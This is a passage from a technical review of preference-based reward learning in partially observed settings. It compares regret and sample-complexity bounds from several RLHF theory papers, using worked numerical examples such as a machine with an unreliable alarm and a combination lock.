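The preprint does not derive how this bound depends on $M$, but the rate follows from Lemma F.19. After enough iterations, the parameter error and the leading term of the belief-error bound both fall as $1/\sqrt M$, up to a logarithmic factor. The last two terms of the reward bound are of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_{b,\text{EM}}}$ when the belief error is small, so they fall only as $M^{-1/4}$. Reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many unlabelled trajectories, and for them to fall as fast as the statistical term, $M$ has to grow as $N^2$.

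The reward bound does not keep falling even at this rate as $M$ grows, because the belief-error bound contains two other terms. One is proportional to $\sqrt{c_b/T}$, and its contribution to the reward bound falls as $M^{-1/8}$. The other is the remainder of order $\log(N)/T$, which does not depend on $M$. For the 50-step trajectories considered earlier, the remainder alone exceeds 1, so the bound stays vacuous even with unlimited data for the model.

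The previous section's refinements improve the rate if the comparisons cover every direction. The mismatch term then falls as $1/\sqrt M$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many trajectories. This continues until the term reaches a remainder that shrinks as $N$ grows.

| Unlabelled trajectories | Parameter error | Belief part of reward bound (preprint, before the floor) | Mismatch term (refined, with coverage) |
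|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100M$ | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| $10{,}000M$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The favourable example in the previous section assumed that the transitions were known exactly and that the observation distributions were off by at most 0.005. For the original machine, a learner that knows the switching probability needs about 2,000 trajectories of 200 readings each to estimate the alarm's accuracy with a standard error of 0.005. If it has to estimate the switching probability as well, it needs about 55,000.

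## Reward models that read the whole history

A learner can also fit a reward without a POMDP model, using a function $f$ that scores each sequence $\tau$ of actions and observations. The score $f(\tau)$ serves as the total reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

The inputs are exact because the learner has the full record. The learner doesn't need a stability condition, a starting model close to the truth, or labels for the hidden states. The function $f$ can even describe a person with wrong beliefs about the environment, since it only has to reproduce that person's choices.

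In principle this approach is at least as general as the belief-based one. The true filter turns a history into beliefs, so the belief-based reward is itself a function of the history. The difficulty is the number of labels. In the model-based approach, unlabelled recordings teach the learner how earlier readings bear on the present state, and the labels only have to fit the weights. Here the labels have to teach both. (The machine's figures in this section, and the numbers put into the bounds, are not from the papers.)

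### How many histories there are

With two observations and two actions, each step has four possible outcomes, so 10 steps give $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ histories. If each history has its own score, unrelated to the others, the comparisons have to link all the histories into one connected graph. This takes at least 1,048,575 comparisons, even if each one gave the exact difference between two scores. With 50 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ histories.

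The learner therefore has to assume something about how the scores are related. It could assume, for example, that each score depends only on the last few readings. For the machine that switches condition with probability 0.4, a belief computed from only the last three readings is within 0.002 of the belief computed from the full history. Eight scores per step, one for each pattern of three readings, would then be nearly enough. This works because the machine's current condition soon depends very little on its earlier ones, which also keeps the filter stable. If the machine rarely switches, the learner needs more readings, and each extra reading doubles the number of scores.

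Learning even a short memory from labels can take many comparisons. The belief-based totals for "alarm, quiet" and "quiet, alarm" differ by 0.069. If the weight on a fault is −1, the person prefers the first 48.3 per cent of the time, and a learner needs about 3,300 comparisons of this pair to put that rate two standard errors away from 50 per cent. A learner with a POMDP can work out the effect of the order from unlabelled recordings.

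Labels depend only on the total rewards, so they also don't determine when the reward was earned. A history-based model could assign the whole score to the last step and fit equally well. This doesn't change which policy is best for trajectories of length $T$, but it makes the scores of individual steps hard to interpret.

### A hidden state inside the person

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the learner sees the environment's state but not the state of the person giving feedback. The main example is someone reading a language model's output, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reader may become amused, frustrated or more confident that the text is making progress, and this affects their feedback.

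They call the model a PORMDP. At step $t$ the learner sees the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment moves to its next state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The person has an *internal reward-state* $u_t$, drawn from a distribution $w_t$ that may depend on everything so far, including earlier internal states:

$$
u_t\sim w_t(s_1,u_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},u_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t).
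$$

The reward at step $t$ is $r_t(s_t,u_t,a_t)$. The person gives feedback at $p$ chosen steps of the trajectory. This feedback has mean $\sigma_t(r_t)$ if they score one trajectory and $\sigma_t(r_t^{(1)}-r_t^{(2)})$ if they compare two, where $\sigma_t$ is increasing. An ordinary comparison has $p=1$, with the only label at the end.

The learner never sees $u_t$, so it cannot learn $w_t$. Kausik and colleagues prove that it does not have to. A policy's expected return depends only on $g_t(\tau_t)$, the distribution of $u_t$ given the observed history $\tau_t$ up to step $t$, which is a belief about the person. To make the problem tractable, they then assume that the history fixes the internal state, so $g_t$ returns a single value. The reward becomes

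$$
f_t(\tau_t)=r_t\big(s_t,\,g_t(\tau_t),\,a_t\big),
$$

which is a history-based reward. The learner knows a class of functions $\mathcal F_t$ that contains $f_t$, but not which member it is.

Ignoring the internal state can seriously hurt performance even in a simple environment. In one of their examples, the environment starts in state 1 and then moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The person approves a trajectory if the agent takes action 2 until state 2 first appears, and action 1 from then on. An agent with memory can always do this, but one that sees only the current state and the time cannot tell, in state 1 at the third step, whether state 2 has already appeared. It therefore fails at least a quarter of the time, however much data it has.

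### How this differs from a hidden environment state

| | Internal reward-state (Kausik and colleagues) | Hidden state (Zolnouri and Cayci) |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | The person | The environment |
| Affects | Rewards and feedback | The next state, the observations and the reward |
| Changes according to | Any rule based on the history | The previous state and action |
| The learner also sees | The environment's true state | Only actions and noisy observations |
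| Evidence about it | Feedback only | Observations, even without feedback |

The last row matters most for how much labelled data learning requires. Unlabelled recordings can be used to estimate how often a machine breaks, but not how a reader's frustration builds up, even if there are a million of them.

Neither model is a special case of the other. A PORMDP requires the next observed state to depend only on the current one and the action, and the machine's alarm violates this requirement. If the machine switches with probability 0.05, another alarm follows "alarm, alarm" 62 per cent of the time but follows "quiet, alarm" only 51 per cent of the time. The reward does fit a PORMDP, because the true belief is a fixed function of the history and could serve as $u_t$. Treating the entire history as the state would make the transitions fit too, but the number of states would then be exponential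 in $T$.

### Algorithms and regret bounds

Kausik and colleagues study a learner that acts, receives feedback and improves. They measure its *regret* over $n$ rounds, the total expected return it loses by not following the best policy from the start:

$$
\text{Regret}(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[V(\pi^\star)-V(\pi_k)\big].
$$

Their first algorithm, POR-UCRL, estimates the transition probabilities by maximum likelihood and the reward functions by least squares. It keeps a set of plausible alternatives around each estimate and, like Liu and colleagues' algorithm in the previous section, acts on the most favourable combination. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is with high probability at most

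$$
\tilde O\Big(\Big(pS\sqrt{TA}+\sum_t\sqrt{d_{E,t}\,d_{C,t}}\Big)\sqrt n\Big),
$$

where the sum runs over the $p$ feedback steps and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the environment. It stays polynomial because the algorithm uses the fact that the observed states are Markov.

The second term bounds the loss from learning the reward and the memory together. The *eluder dimension* $d_{E,t}$ is the length of the longest sequence of histories in which no history's score is determined by the scores of the earlier ones. $d_{C,t}$ is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of $\mathcal F_t$. Both are about $d$ for a reward that is linear in $d$ known features of the history, and about a million for a reward with a separate score for each of a million histories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this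 term guarantees an average loss below 0.1 after 10,000 rounds with ten features, but only after $10^{14}$ rounds with a million separate scores.

A second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, adds a bonus to uncertain trajectories instead of searching over sets of models. The bonus is the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions, averaged over the trajectories a policy produces. Kausik and colleagues note that these bonuses are computable for many reward classes.

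Both algorithms require $\sigma_t$ and its inverse to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in input. For the logistic function, the constant for the inverse grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. The printed regret bound does not show this constant.

### Feedback along the way

The lock in the previous section gives no signal until the whole code of 20 presses is correct. Kausik and colleagues consider a lock that also clicks after each press if the code so far is correct. With reliable clicks, someone can find the code in only about 20 tests by trying one button at each position. The internal state is *recursive* because whether the code is correct so far depends on whether it was correct one step earlier and on the latest press.

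POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI do not benefit from the clicks, because they learn the reward at each step separately. Kausik and colleagues turn to GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns how much reward to expect after each history and action. GOLF requires the prediction at one step to agree with the reward received plus the best prediction at the next, which ties the steps together. They prove a regret bound of order

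$$
pT\sqrt{d_{\text{HABE}}\,d_C\,n},
$$

where $d_C$ now describes the class of predictions. The *history-aware Bellman-eluder dimension* $d_{\text{HABE}}$ measures how hard it is to correct the predictions at one step once those at earlier steps are nearly right. For a clicking lock with $A$ options at each of $T$ positions it equals $A$, while the older version of this dimension is at least $A^T-2$. With two buttons and 20 presses, that is 2 against about a million.

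The saving disappears if feedback comes only at the end, as in a dataset with one label per pair of trajectories. Any algorithm then has regret of order at least $\sqrt{A^T n}$ on some lock. If the person's judgement builds up step by step, asking for it at several points in the trajectory could therefore save far more labels than using a better algorithm with only the final label.

### From comparisons to scores

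POR-UCRL, POR-UCBVI and GOLF all need a score for a single trajectory. They can be run on comparisons by treating two trajectories as one, with reward $f(\tau^{(1)})-f(\tau^{(2)})$, but Kausik and colleagues show that this always fails when both trajectories count towards the loss, unless all policies are equally good. An algorithm that maximises the difference will pair the best policy with the worst. If these are worth 10 and 0, the average loss across the two policies approaches 5 per round instead of shrinking to zero.

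Their reduction keeps the sets of plausible models but chooses the pair differently:

1. Keep every policy that is optimal under at least one plausible model.
2. Among these, pick the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. Run both, collect the comparison and remove the models that no longer fit.

Either policy in a pair could therefore be the best one. As the sets shrink, the difference between the two policies must also shrink. Taking differences increases the eluder dimension by a factor of at most 9 (with a slightly finer tolerance), so the regret bound has the same order as the one for POR-UCRL with scores.

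### General preferences over trajectories

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) lets the probability of preferring one trajectory to another be any function in a known class, without assuming a reward. The only condition is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to one. Its algorithm, PbOP, also compares the most uncertain pair among policies that could still be best. PbOP's regret grows as $\sqrt n$, with factors for the complexity of the transitions and preferences. For linear models, the paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithms and a factor of $\sqrt T$.

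Chen and colleagues' result does not cover POMDPs directly, because the learner sees the states. The result also weakens when choices can be nearly certain. For a logistic preference over $d$ features, their bound on the eluder dimension is proportional to $d$ times the square of the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of $\sigma$. That square is about 6 if the log-odds stay within ±2, and about 30 million if they can reach ±10. They also describe PbOP as computationally inefficient.

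*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) covers some POMDPs. It begins with an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all plausible reward functions give it nearly the same value. If they do, the interface returns that value. Otherwise, the person compares the trajectory with a fixed reference several times, and the interface converts the preference rate into a reward. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward class and the required accuracy, and need not grow with the number of trajectories the algorithm tries.

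A second algorithm, P-OMLE, fits the environment and the reward by maximum likelihood and acts on the most favourable plausible pair. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories and comparisons it needs for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is at most of order

$$
\frac{T^2 d_{\mathcal P}\,|\Pi_{\exp}|^2\ln|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{T^2 d_{\mathcal R}\ln|\mathcal R|}{\rho^2\epsilon^2}.
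$$

Here $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal R$ are the classes of environments and rewards, $d_{\mathcal P}$ and $d_{\mathcal R}$ are their eluder-type dimensions, $|\Pi_{\exp}|$ is the number of policies the learner tries in each round, and $\rho$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$. Wang and colleagues apply the result to observable POMDPs, which Golowich and colleagues study, and to decodable POMDPs, where the last few observations and actions identify the state. The result does not require fast switching, so it covers a persistent fault with a 70 per cent alarm.

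Before Zolnouri and Cayci's preprint, Wang and colleagues had proved a guarantee for learning from comparisons in POMDPs. It bounds the quality of the final policy for a learner that can explore. The preprint instead bounds the error in the reward weights, given a fixed dataset and a particular learned model.

The assumptions behind P-OMLE are demanding. The reward class must contain the true reward. If labels follow true beliefs, the class must include the reward that the true filter produces. Wang and colleagues give the eluder dimension for linear rewards, but not for rewards that pass through a filter with unknown probabilities, so we cannot use their result to find how many comparisons our problem needs. If each step can earn up to 1, $1/\rho^2$ is about 485 million for trajectories of 10 steps. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace this worst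 case.

The learner must also know $\sigma$. In their proof, the person prefers outcome 1 to 2 with probability 0.7, 2 to 3 with probability 0.8, and 1 to 3 with probability 0.903. The logistic function explains this with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing function explains it with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare outcome 2 with a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise. The gamble is worse under the first set of rewards and better under the second. (The paper prints the gamble's probabilities the other way round, which makes outcome 2 better in both cases.)

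### Networks with a memory

In practice, the usual way to connect a million histories is a neural network. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers $m_t$ as its memory and updates it at each step:

$$
m_{t+1}=F(m_t,a_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad f(\tau)=\sum_t h(m_t,a_t).
$$

The filter has the same form, with the belief as its memory and an update rule given by $P$ and $\Phi$. A recurrent reward model has to learn both $F$ and $h$ from the labels. A transformer processes the whole record instead of keeping a running summary, and it learns how much each earlier step should influence the score of a later one. This makes distant events easier to use, but the model has more to learn about which events matter.

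These networks can generalise from few histories if their structure suits the problem, but the guarantees above need a bound on the eluder dimension, and none of the papers derives one for these networks. A small gated recurrent network with 32 memory units and four inputs has about 3,500 weights, while the machine's filter has two unknown probabilities. The difference in labels needed is smaller than these counts suggest, because the weights are far from independent, but a correct POMDP still leaves far fewer parameters to learn.

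Kausik and colleagues conclude from the lock that a learner should use one network for all steps, because separate networks cannot share what they learn about the memory. They cite experiments on multi-step reasoning that also used one network for all steps. Their own argument is theoretical and concerns networks that predict future reward, so it does not show how many comparisons a recurrent or transformer reward model needs.

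One compromise is a *learned belief module*, a network that maps a history to a probability distribution over hidden states. It can be trained on unlabelled recordings, so labels are needed only to fit the reward weights, as with a filter. Besides Deep Belief Markov Models, Zolnouri and Cayci mention flow-based recurrent models, which build flexible distributions by transforming simple ones, but they present no results for either.

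### When a belief module inherits the reward bound

Zolnouri and Cayci state the condition in Remark 4.8. If $\tilde b_t$ is the module's belief, then

$$
\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\tilde b_t-b_t^{\Theta^\star}\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\epsilon_b^{\text{approx}}
$$

must hold on the trajectories that the person compared. The reward proof then goes through with $\epsilon_b^{\text{approx}}$ in place of $\epsilon_b$. The stability number $\alpha$ and the remainder of order $\log(N)/T$ both drop out, unless the module's own guarantee brings them back.

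The belief $b_t^{\Theta^\star}$ depends on the true model, which the learner does not have. A technician who inspects the machine can record its condition but not the correct probability of a fault. Checking that the module's probabilities match the observed frequencies isn't enough. A module that always outputs 0.5 passes this check because the machine is faulty half the time, but the module's error after one reading is 0.2. It also gives every pair a feature difference of zero, so the learner cannot learn anything about faults from the labels.

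Scoring the module's predictions against inspected states is more informative. After one reading, the module that always reports 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the true belief has an error of 0.21. The learner does not know that 0.21 is the lowest achievable error, so it can tell which of two modules is better but not how far the better one is from the true belief.

The condition must also hold on every compared trajectory. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 trajectories. To be 95 per cent confident that the condition holds on all of them, a learner that divides the risk equally can allow each a failure probability of at most 1 in 40,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 120,000 test trajectories with known true beliefs and no failures. The version of the reward bound that averages belief error over comparisons would relax this requirement, but the learner would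 still need the true beliefs to measure the average. The test trajectories would also have to resemble the compared ones, since a module trained on one sequence of actions may be inaccurate on another.

An engineer can compute the true beliefs in a simulator and check the condition directly. The result applies to the real environment only if the simulator's transition and observation probabilities are close to the real ones. Showing that they are close requires bounding the same model error that the module was meant to avoid.

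## Learned models for choosing comparisons and planning

So far the learned model has had one task, which is to turn recorded trajectories into features for the reward fit. Even when the states are visible and this task disappears, the learner may need a model for two others. It can run the model forward to produce new trajectories for the person to compare. And once it has a reward, it needs some way to predict how much of that reward a new policy would collect. A wrong feature biases the weights, whereas a wrong prediction can lead the learner to choose a bad policy even if the weights are right. (The machine's figures in this section, and the numbers put into the bounds, are not from the papers.)

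### Planning for the worst plausible case

Suppose the learner has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot try anything out. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this case with visible states and a reward that may depend on the whole trajectory. Their learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, but it doesn't rely on the best fit alone. It keeps a set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well. From the recorded state changes it builds a similar set $\mathcal P$ of plausible transition models. It then chooses the policy

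$$
\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R,\;P\in\mathcal P}\big\{J(\pi;r,P)-J_{\text{ref}}(r)\big\},
$$

where $J(\pi;r,P)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ if the reward is $r$ and the environment follows $P$. The second term is the average reward of some reference trajectories, for example the second ones in the compared pairs.

In this approach, called *pessimism*, the learner judges each policy by the least favourable combination that still fits the data. The exploring algorithms of the previous section can do the opposite because new data correct their mistakes, but an offline learner gets no such correction before it deploys the policy.

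The reference term is needed because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. Suppose there are two plausible rewards. Policy A beats the recorded behaviour by 1 under the first and 3 under the second, while policy B beats it by 2 and 0.5. A is the safer choice because its smallest margin is 1, compared with 0.5 for B. But if the recorded behaviour happens to score 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second, the totals are 1 and 8 for A and 2 and 5.5 for B. A learner that compared only the smallest totals would pick B.

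Zhan and colleagues compare the chosen policy with any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, which may be the best one. With high probability,

$$
J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac cN}\left(\frac{C_r}{\rho}\sqrt{\log\frac{\mathcal N_r}{\delta}}+T\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\log\frac{T\mathcal N_P}{\delta}}\right).
$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant, $r_{\max}$ is the largest total reward, $\rho$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences, and $\mathcal N_r$ and $\mathcal N_P$ measure the size of the reward and transition classes. The first term comes from the labels and the second from the unknown transitions. Only the first contains $1/\rho$, because the learner sees the state changes directly. With $T=10$ steps and $r_{\max}=5$, $1/\rho$ is 150 and $Tr_{\max}$ is 50. With $r_{\max}=10$, they are about 22,000 and 100, so the labels become the main limit on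 learning when the person's choices can be nearly certain.

The coefficients $C_r$ and $C_P$ describe *coverage*. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r$ be its error in the reward difference between two trajectories. Then

$$
C_r=\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{target, reference}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[e_r^2]}}
$$

(or zero if this is negative). It measures how large an error can be on the target policy when the error is small on the compared pairs. $C_P$ does the same for errors in the transition probabilities. The data need to cover only the target policy, because pessimism gives a low score to policies missing from the data. If the target is the reference behaviour itself, $C_r$ is zero, and with known transitions the learner's policy is at least as good as that behaviour, with high probability.

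The planning step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the restriction to plausible rewards with a penalty. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the theory of the offline problem as relatively limited and calls achieving sufficient conservatism a primary challenge.

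### Why the data must cover whole trajectories

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the learner observes the reward of every step, and data that cover each state and action separately are often enough. Such data are not enough for learning from comparisons of trajectories. For example, suppose an agent chooses action $a$ or $b$ at each of two steps, and let $u$ and $v$ be the extra reward for choosing $a$ over $b$ at the first and second steps, respectively. The recordings contain only "$a$, then $b$" and "$b$, then $a$", in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step.

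Comparing the two kinds of recording reveals only $u-v$. The best plan is "$a$, then $a$" if $u=v=1$ and "$b$, then $b$" if $u=v=-1$. In both cases, either recording is equally likely to be preferred, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart and, whatever it does, loses at least 1 in one of them. A learner that saw the reward of each step would find $u$ and $v$ immediately.

Zhan and colleagues prove this in general. The per-step ratio is the largest factor by which any state-action pair is more frequent under the target policy than in the data. They show that for any limit on this ratio above 1, there are problems where no method's loss shrinks as $N$ grows, even if the reward is a sum over steps. The ratio must instead compare the frequencies of whole trajectories, and they show that some dependence on this larger ratio is unavoidable. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that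 offline learning is harder from trajectory-wise feedback than from stepwise rewards.

The two ratios can differ greatly. If the recordings of the 20-press lock contain random button presses, the correct code has a per-step ratio of 2 and a trajectory ratio of $2^{20}$, or about a million. When the second trajectories are the reference, the coefficient $C_r$ is at most the square root of the trajectory ratio, and it can be far smaller if the rewards have a simple form. In the lock, a reward with a separate weight for each correct press would need far less coverage than one that gives every code its own score.

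Another way to avoid this difficulty is to ask about single actions. In a variant that Zhan and colleagues also analyse, the person sees a state and two actions and says which leads to more reward if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The learner estimates the advantage of each action and chooses the action with the largest estimate, without any transition model. Coverage then concerns states and actions, and the factor $1/\rho$ depends on the largest advantage, which can be much smaller than the largest total reward. The guarantee requires near-ties between the best action and the others to be rare. It also requires the person to know how the environment responds and how much reward optimal behaviour would bring, which the learner does not know.

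### Choosing which trajectories to compare

A fixed dataset may contain few useful pairs. If the reward has one feature with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses the feature difference $z$ of each pair, a comparison adds $z^2\sigma'(z)$ to the information about the weight. This is largest at $z\approx2.4$, where the person picks the better trajectory 92 per cent of the time. About 230 such comparisons give a standard error of 0.1. Reaching the same standard error takes about 40,000 comparisons with $z=0.1$, because the person's choices are nearly random, and about 4,700 with $z=8$, because the person nearly always picks the better trajectory.

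A learned model can supply better pairs without new experiments in the real environment. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this called Sim-OPRL. It starts with recordings that carry no rewards or preferences, fits a model of the environment and simulates trajectories for a person to compare. It combines the two approaches described above, using pessimism about behaviour outside the recorded data, where the model may be wrong, and optimism when selecting comparisons, so that the person compares trajectories from policies that might be the best. The paper proves a bound on the number of samples needed, which depends on how well the recordings cover the optimal policy. It does not claim to handle hidden states.

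When the states are visible, an inaccurate simulator harms the reward fit less than an inaccurate filter. The person judges the simulated trajectory as shown, and the learner computes the trajectory's features from the same states, so the label is valid even if the trajectory could never happen. The learner may waste questions on impossible behaviour, but the answers do not bias the weights if the reward model is correct.

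When states are hidden, the outcome depends on what the learner shows the person. If it simulates the machine with the unreliable alarm and shows only the readings, the person interprets them using the true alarm accuracy while the learner uses its estimate, so the weight on a fault is biased again. But the simulator also generates the hidden states, and the learner can display those ("faulty at steps 3 and 4"). The person can then judge the states directly, and the learner can count faulty steps exactly without a filter, so a wrong alarm accuracy no longer distorts the weight. This works only if the model's states have names that the person understands, and unlabelled recordings don't provide such names. It also assumes that people judge a described fault as they would a real one.

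### Starting from demonstrations

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) combines recorded expert demonstrations with comparisons that the learner requests later. Its theory assumes that the states are visible and finite in number, and that the transition probabilities are unknown. The algorithm, BRIDGE, first uses the demonstrations to imitate the expert and estimate the transition probabilities. It then keeps only the policies whose trajectory distributions under the estimated model are close to the imitating policy's in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In each round, it compares two of these policies, chosen because their difference in reward and the transitions they would meet are uncertain.

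For $m$ demonstrations and $n$ rounds of comparisons, the regret is with high probability at most

$$
\tilde O\left(\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\log\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)}+\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt{m\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right),
$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any part of the environment. Take 1,000 rounds and $\gamma_{\min}=0.01$, and ignore constants and the hidden logarithms. The expression is about 36 with 1,000 demonstrations and 4 with 100,000.

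For a fixed number of rounds, the bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The analysis assumes that the expert follows the optimal policy, so unlimited demonstrations would show the learner what to do without any comparisons. The bound does not cover an expert who makes systematic mistakes, which is the case where we would most want a person's preferences to help.

Macuglia and colleagues also give an explicit radius for the policy set, so we can check when the set excludes any policies. With two states, two actions, 10 steps, $\gamma_{\min}=0.1$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the radius is 1.96 for 5,000 demonstrations. A Hellinger distance never exceeds 1.41 under either usual definition, so the set contains every policy. With 100,000 demonstrations the radius is 0.37, which is small enough to exclude some policies. In their experiments, on discrete tasks and simulated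 robots with continuous controls, BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or online preference learning alone. The method can evidently help in settings that its finite-state theory does not cover.

### Preferences as evidence about the model

The labels can also help correct the model. The learner that assumed the alarm was 80 per cent accurate, when it was really 70 per cent accurate, inferred a weight of −1.36 from comparisons of "alarm, alarm" with "quiet, quiet". The true weight was −2. From comparisons of "alarm, quiet" with "quiet, alarm", it would infer −1.68. With the true model, both pairs give −2. The disagreement between the two estimates is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, and a learner that fitted the alarm's accuracy and the weight together could use it to correct both.

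The signal is weak. Even if the learner knows the first weight precisely, it needs about 23,000 comparisons of the second pair to detect the disagreement at two standard errors. If the learner knows the switching probability, about 2,500 independent pairs of successive readings would reveal the wrong accuracy just as clearly, without any labels. This use of preferences also depends on the person's own beliefs being right. If the person overrates the alarm and the learner does not, the method would change an accurate model to match the person's mistake.

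### From a reward bound to the value of a policy

Zolnouri and Cayci's Corollary G.5 extends their bound on the reward weights to the *value* of a policy, the expected sum of future rewards in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much, for some $\gamma$ below 1. It takes the policy that generated the data and compares its value under the estimated weights with its value under the true ones:

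$$
\sup_b\big|V^\pi_{\tilde\mu}(b)-V^\pi_{\mu^\star}(b)\big|\le\frac{B_r}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt\zeta}\;\varepsilon ,
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the right-hand side of Theorem 6.9. The proof is short. The reward at any step changes by at most $B_r\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|$, the discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the ordinary distance is at most $1/\sqrt\zeta$ times the distance in the theorem's norm.

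The last of these steps makes the corollary vacuous, just as it did for the weight along a direction that no comparison covers. The ridge term of $\varepsilon$ divided by $\sqrt\zeta$ is $2r_\mu$, so the value bound can never be smaller than

$$
\frac{2B_rr_\mu}{1-\gamma}.
$$

The limit on the size of the weights already guarantees this much without data, so the corollary is vacuous for every number of comparisons and every choice of $\zeta$, even with a perfect model of the environment.

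The cause is the inequality $\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I\succeq\zeta I$, which drops the comparisons' contribution, $\tilde\Sigma$. If the comparisons cover every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$ is at least $\lambda>0$, then $\sqrt{\lambda+\zeta}$ can replace $\sqrt\zeta$ in the corollary. The ridge term then contributes $2r_\mu\sqrt{\zeta/(\lambda+\zeta)}$, which goes to zero as $\zeta$ does.

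The next table uses the same settings as the reward-learning simulation, with five features and $TB_r=r_\mu=1$. It assumes unlimited comparisons and sets $\lambda$ to its highest possible value, 0.8. With 10-step trajectories and $\gamma=0.9$, all values lie between −1 and 1.

| Belief error | Corollary G.5 | With coverage $\lambda=0.8$ | Limit without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2 |
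| 0.01 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2 |

The original bound gets slightly worse as the beliefs improve, because $\zeta$ shrinks along with the belief error. The repaired bound becomes informative once the belief error falls to between 0.01 and 0.001.

Full coverage is also more than a comparison between two policies needs. If $v$ is the difference between their average feature totals, the error in the predicted reward difference is

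$$
|v^\top(\tilde\mu-\mu^\star)|\le\|v\|_{(\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}}\,\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}.
$$

With a linear reward, the first factor corresponds to Zhan and colleagues' $C_r$. Suppose the delivery robot's comparisons have a mean squared difference of 1 in distance and 0.01 in battery use, the two differences are uncorrelated, and $\zeta$ is negligible. The factor is then 1 for policies that differ by one unit of distance and 10 for policies that differ by one unit of battery use. A reward estimate can therefore be accurate enough to choose the shorter route but too inaccurate to decide when to recharge.

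### New actions and new histories

Even a repaired corollary would cover only the error in the reward weights. Zolnouri and Cayci compare the learned and true beliefs on the same recorded actions and observations, which suits fitting the reward because the recordings already exist. They leave policy optimisation to future work and place the divergence between "different closed-loop action sequences" outside their scope. Their filtering experiment, which uses models with 20 states and 10 actions and trajectories of 25 steps, also excludes this divergence because it fixes the actions in advance and runs both filters on identical histories.

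A policy that acts on its beliefs changes what happens next. Suppose a repair costs 0.72 and is worth 1 if the machine is faulty and nothing if it is sound, so a repair is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.72. After a first alarm, the correct probability is 0.70, and the machine should keep running. A learner that estimates the alarm's accuracy at 80 per cent believes the probability is 0.80 and orders a repair. The first reading is an alarm half the time, so in half of all runs the two policies choose different actions after one step. Their histories then differ, so their beliefs can no longer be compared on the same history. If nobody repaired the machine while the log was being recorded, the repair may also lead to situations that the log doesn't contain.

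Diverging histories need not cause a large loss. The unnecessary repair after one alarm causes an average loss of only 0.02, because the decision was close. Planning requires a limit on the accumulated loss, which a bound on belief error along old recordings doesn't provide.

A cruder argument does. It is not in the preprint, but it is a standard way to compare two simulations. Run the same policy in the learned and the true environment, and let both draw the same states and observations whenever possible. At each step they part with probability at most $\eta_P+\eta_\Phi$, the largest errors in the transition and observation distributions. After $t$ steps they have parted with probability at most $t(\eta_P+\eta_\Phi)$, and from then on the reward at a step can differ by up to $2B_rr_\mu$. Summing over $T$ steps, the undiscounted total reward $J$ satisfies

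$$
|J_\Theta(\pi)-J_{\Theta^\star}(\pi)|\le T(T-1)\,B_rr_\mu\,(\eta_P+\eta_\Phi).
$$

This holds for every policy that chooses actions from the history, including one that acts on wrong beliefs, and it does not require the stability number $\alpha$ to be below 1. If the learner finds the best policy for its learned model and learned reward, the loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

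$$
2\Big[T(T-1)\,B_rr_\mu\,(\eta_P+\eta_\Phi)+TB_r\,\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|\Big].
$$

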